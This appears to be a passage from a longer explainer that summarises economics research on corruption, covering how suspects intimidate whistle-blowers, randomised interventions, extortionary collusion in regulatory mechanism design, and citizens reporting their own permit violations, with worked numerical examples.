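*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an inspector who knows whether a suspect has committed an offence but can't prove it. She either complains to the designer or says nothing. The suspect never sees her report, but he sees whether the designer intervenes, for instance by opening an investigation. He can commit in advance to punishing her if the designer intervenes.

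In the main example, the suspect gains 5 from the offence. He loses 10 from an intervention if he is guilty and nothing if he is innocent. An inspector gains 4 from intervention against a guilty suspect if she complained and 1 if she didn't. If the suspect punishes her, he loses 20 for each unit of harm he inflicts.

Suppose the designer intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise. The suspect threatens to harm the inspector by 5 after any intervention. Complaining would then leave her with −1, so she says nothing, and the designer sees a clean record and does nothing. The suspect keeps his 5 and avoids the 100 that the punishment would have cost him.

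This also works against any number of inspectors, as long as the suspect can punish them all. A corrupt official might punish a whole village by cutting off its services.

### Intervening without a complaint

Now let the designer intervene with probability σ₁ after a complaint and σ₀ after silence. If the suspect threatens a punishment of *r*, a guilty suspect's inspector complains if

σ₁(4 − r) ≥ σ₀(1 − r).

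To silence her, he therefore needs a punishment of at least (4σ₁ − σ₀)/(σ₁ − σ₀). He must also carry it out with probability σ₀ even though she obeyed him, because he can't tell whether a complaint caused the intervention. Silencing her costs him σ₀(10 + 20*r*) on average:

| Chance of intervention after a complaint | Chance after silence | Punishment needed to silence her | Average cost of silencing her | His best gain from offending |
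|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 100% | 5% | 4.16 | 4.66 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.33 | 4.83 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 4.35 | 5.04 | 0 |

In the last row, silencing her costs him more than he gains from the offence. If he lets her complain, he loses half of 10, which equals his gain from the offence, so a slightly higher chance of intervention after complaints would make him strictly prefer honesty.

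The designer does best here by ignoring half of all complaints. If the designer acted on every complaint, an intervention would be stronger evidence that the reporter had complained, so a milder punishment would be enough to silence her. The designer would then need to intervene about 5.4% of the time when the reporter stays silent, instead of 5.2%. A government that doesn't want to look as if it is protecting criminals might accept this increase, which is small in this example.

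Once the policy has deterred the offence, nobody complains, and every intervention is against innocent suspects, which may harm them. In the example the suspect loses nothing, but the inspector loses 2 each time, and the designer has to pay for the investigation.

If intervention also hurts innocent suspects, intervening more often can encourage offending. Suppose intervention lowers an innocent suspect's payoff by 4.5, and the designer intervenes after 55% of complaints and in 10% of cases where the reporter stays silent. A suspect expects −0.5 from offending and −0.45 from staying honest, so he stays honest. If the designer intervenes in 20% of the silent cases instead, the expected payoff from honesty falls to −0.9 and he commits the offence.

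Chassang and Padró i Miquel give a British example of how a policy like this might encourage complaints. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only after a credible complaint, so a company under investigation could suspect its own auditor of complaining. The panel then began investigating a number of companies every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from about 4 a year to about 50. They treat this as only a suggestive anecdote, since other explanations are possible.

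### Learning from reports that nobody can verify

A lack of complaints can mean that there is little crime or that threats are keeping people from reporting it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under a single policy, any complaint rate is consistent with any crime rate, so the complaint rate can't be used to estimate crime.

Comparing complaint rates under two policies can also mislead. Some inspectors are malicious and want the designer to intervene against innocent people. In one example, if the designer switches to intervening equally often with and without a complaint, complaints can fall from 70% of cases to 30% while crime rises from zero to 30%. Malicious inspectors stop lying because they no longer gain from it, but the extra interventions push some honest suspects into crime.

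The comparison becomes reliable if the designer multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Doubling both doubles everything that depends on an intervention, including what the inspector gains from a complaint, the punishment she expects and what the suspect loses by inflicting it. The two have no reason to treat each other differently unless the suspect changes his mind about the offence. Since the gain from offending hasn't doubled, he can only switch from crime to honesty. Any change in complaints must therefore come from suspects who have stopped offending.

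Suppose the designer moves from probabilities of 25% and 5% to 50% and 10%, and complaints fall from 30% of cases to 12%. At least 18% of suspects must have stopped offending. A rise of 18 percentage points would imply the same. The 18% is only a lower bound, so the other 82% might all still be offending, most of them without a complaint against them.

This suggests a practical procedure in which the designer first narrows the gap between the two probabilities until inspectors start to complain, then raises both in proportion until complaints fall far enough. Ortner and Chassang's test for secret wages also used reports to judge a policy without measuring crime directly, but it assumed that inspectors didn't accuse innocent people.

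Inspectors must believe that the designer will act at random. One solution is to build the randomness into the survey. The inspector privately chooses between two lotteries, one that triggers an intervention 50% of the time and one that triggers it 5% of the time. The designer records only the result, so no record shows which lottery she chose, but the designer can still work out the total number of complaints. If 14% of the lotteries trigger an intervention, 20% of inspectors must have chosen the first one, because (14 − 5)/(50 − 5) = 0.2.

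These inferences assume that suspects and inspectors respond to each policy as the theory predicts. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend checking the inferences against direct measurements of corruption, even if the designer can collect only a small sample.

### How common retaliation is

Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study, 57–67% suffered retaliation. The range reflects cases where the facts were unclear. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Fear of retaliation was a reason not to report in at least 43% of cases.

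These figures can't show how often threats work, because the sample leaves out anyone a threat silenced. The sample is also small and mostly American. Retaliation may be more common in famous cases like these, because it makes a better story.

Only four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Famous cases probably understate how many people report anonymously. Beri and Baker recommend accepting anonymous tips, but anonymity gives little protection when only one or two people could have known about the offence. Interventions that don't need a complaint are most useful in those cases.

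### When the threat is a false report

An inspector whose evidence is soft can also demand money from an innocent suspect by threatening a false report, or from a guilty suspect by threatening to exaggerate. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2023), in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion*, study an inspector who can extort a supplier in this way. The inspector sees a rough signal of the supplier's cost, and the supplier knows both his cost and her signal.

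Under ordinary collusion, if either party refuses a side contract, each plays the official mechanism on its own. By the collusion-proofness principle, the designer can then consider only contracts under which no side deal makes both parties better off. That condition doesn't depend on how the parties would divide the gains, so their relative bargaining power doesn't matter to the designer.

Under extortionary collusion, the side contract also specifies what one party will report if the other refuses the deal. Ann made this kind of threat against Bob in Quesada's example. A deal can leave one party worse off than honest play would have, so it matters who makes the threats.

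If the supplier has at least as much bargaining power as the inspector, hiring her is worthless to the designer. The supplier knows everything she knows, so he can work out the least she would accept and pay her exactly that. He then dictates both reports, so the designer learns nothing from hers about what she saw.

If the inspector is stronger, she has to extract money from someone whose cost she doesn't know. She is in the same position as a briber who doesn't know the price of silence, and the designer benefits from her difficulty.

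For example, suppose a job is worth £100 to the designer and the supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. Without an inspector, the designer does best by offering £50, which earns it £25 on average. Now suppose an inspector with all the bargaining power sees a signal that is either "high" or "low". With one of the signals that Mookherjee and Tsumagari describe, the designer can use the following scheme:

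- It pays the pair £1.11 whatever happens, plus £50 if the supplier does the job.
- If the inspector reports a low signal, the supplier gets all of this money.
- If she reports a high signal, the supplier gets £55 for doing the job. The inspector keeps the £1.11 but pays the extra £5.

After a high signal, the supplier does the job about 22% of the time, so the inspector breaks even on average. At the higher price, the supplier does some jobs he would have refused at £50, and the designer's average earnings rise to about £25.26. The £1.11 is there to prevent extortion. Without it, an inspector who saw a high signal would do better to report a low one, or to threaten to do so unless the supplier paid her.

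The same scheme loses the designer £1.11 if the supplier is the stronger bargainer. Doing the job adds only £50 to the pair's joint income, so the supplier does it only when his cost is below £50, as he would without an inspector.

The gain of £0.26 is small, though a better scheme may exist. The working-paper version, *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2022), considers a single indivisible job and schemes that don't randomise. When an inspector is worth hiring, the designer's payoff rises with the inspector's bargaining power and is highest when she has all of it. Even then, the designer does worse than under ordinary collusion.

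### Shifting power towards the inspector

One way to strengthen inspectors is to stop suspects from choosing them. Mookherjee and Tsumagari cite the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat and a similar reform in Italy. From 2011, auditors of Italian towns' budgets were assigned at random instead of chosen by the mayor. A 2020 study by Silvia Vanutelli found that property tax collections, budget surpluses and debt repayments increased, especially in towns with a higher risk of corruption.

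Both reforms fit the theory, but neither tests it in isolation, because an auditor whom the client can't rehire has less reason to please that client even if nobody makes threats.

The inspector again adds nothing if the designer contracts only with her and lets her hire the supplier on her own terms. The designer needs its own contract with the supplier, so that the supplier can fall back on it when the inspector makes demands.

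Designers often penalise reports that contradict each other, but a supplier can also use these penalties to extort an honest inspector by threatening to contradict her. Mookherjee and Tsumagari solve this by giving the inspector an extra option that guarantees her a fixed payment whatever the supplier reports. With that addition, the collusion-proofness principle still holds. Their proof requires the supplier to know what the inspector has seen, and they leave open whether the principle holds if he doesn't.

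### Citizens who report themselves

Payments that deter bribery can encourage extortion. Angelucci and Russo (2015), in *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports*, consider officials who issue permits after checking whether applicants have followed the rules. Suppose a permit is worth 100 to a citizen, and an official who makes the wrong decision expects a penalty of 20. An ineligible citizen would pay up to 100 for a permit, so to deter bribery the official must earn at least 80 more for refusing than for approving. But if he earns more than 20 extra for refusing, he can profitably refuse eligible citizens too, or demand payment for approving them, so no salary based only on his decisions can prevent both bribery and extortion.

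If the government has to tolerate either bribery or extortion, it does better to tolerate bribery. A citizen who breaks the rules and gets caught then has to pay a bribe for her permit, which gives her some reason to comply. Extortion takes the whole value of the permit from citizens who complied, so they have no reason to follow the rules or even to apply.

Angelucci and Russo's solution is to let citizens report their own violations before the official decides. If a citizen does so, the government refuses the permit and pays the official 80. Otherwise, the official decides for himself and earns the same whether he grants or refuses the permit.

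An eligible citizen can now ignore a demand for money. Once she has declined to report herself, the official gains nothing by refusing her and risks the penalty of 20. An ineligible citizen who hasn't paid a bribe expects a refusal, so she may as well report herself. The official then earns 80, the same as a bribe of 100 minus the penalty. Nobody has to check whether the reports are true.

The bonuses may cost more than they are worth. If each pound of public spending costs society £1.50, the scheme is worthwhile only if an undeserved permit does more than 120 of damage. The bonus may also have to be larger if the brokers have a long-standing relationship with the official.

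Another objection is that honesty may not be the only equilibrium. An ineligible citizen loses the permit whether or not she reports herself, so she may stay quiet. If the official thinks she will, he expects no bonus and will take the bribe. Angelucci and Russo assume that indifferent citizens follow the government's instructions. They also suggest a small reward for reporting, such as a refund of the application fee, so that ineligible citizens are no longer indifferent.

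But the refund, combined with the bonus, could encourage the extortion that the scheme is supposed to prevent. An eligible citizen who is convinced that the official will refuse her would also rather report herself and take the refund, and the official would collect 80. In the model she has no reason to believe this, because refusing her would cost him 20. Angelucci and Russo would have the government take her report after she meets the official but before he files his decision, so that he can't commit to a refusal in advance. However, an official who sees hundreds of applicants might accept the loss of 20 a few times to gain a reputation for refusing anyone who doesn't pay or report herself.
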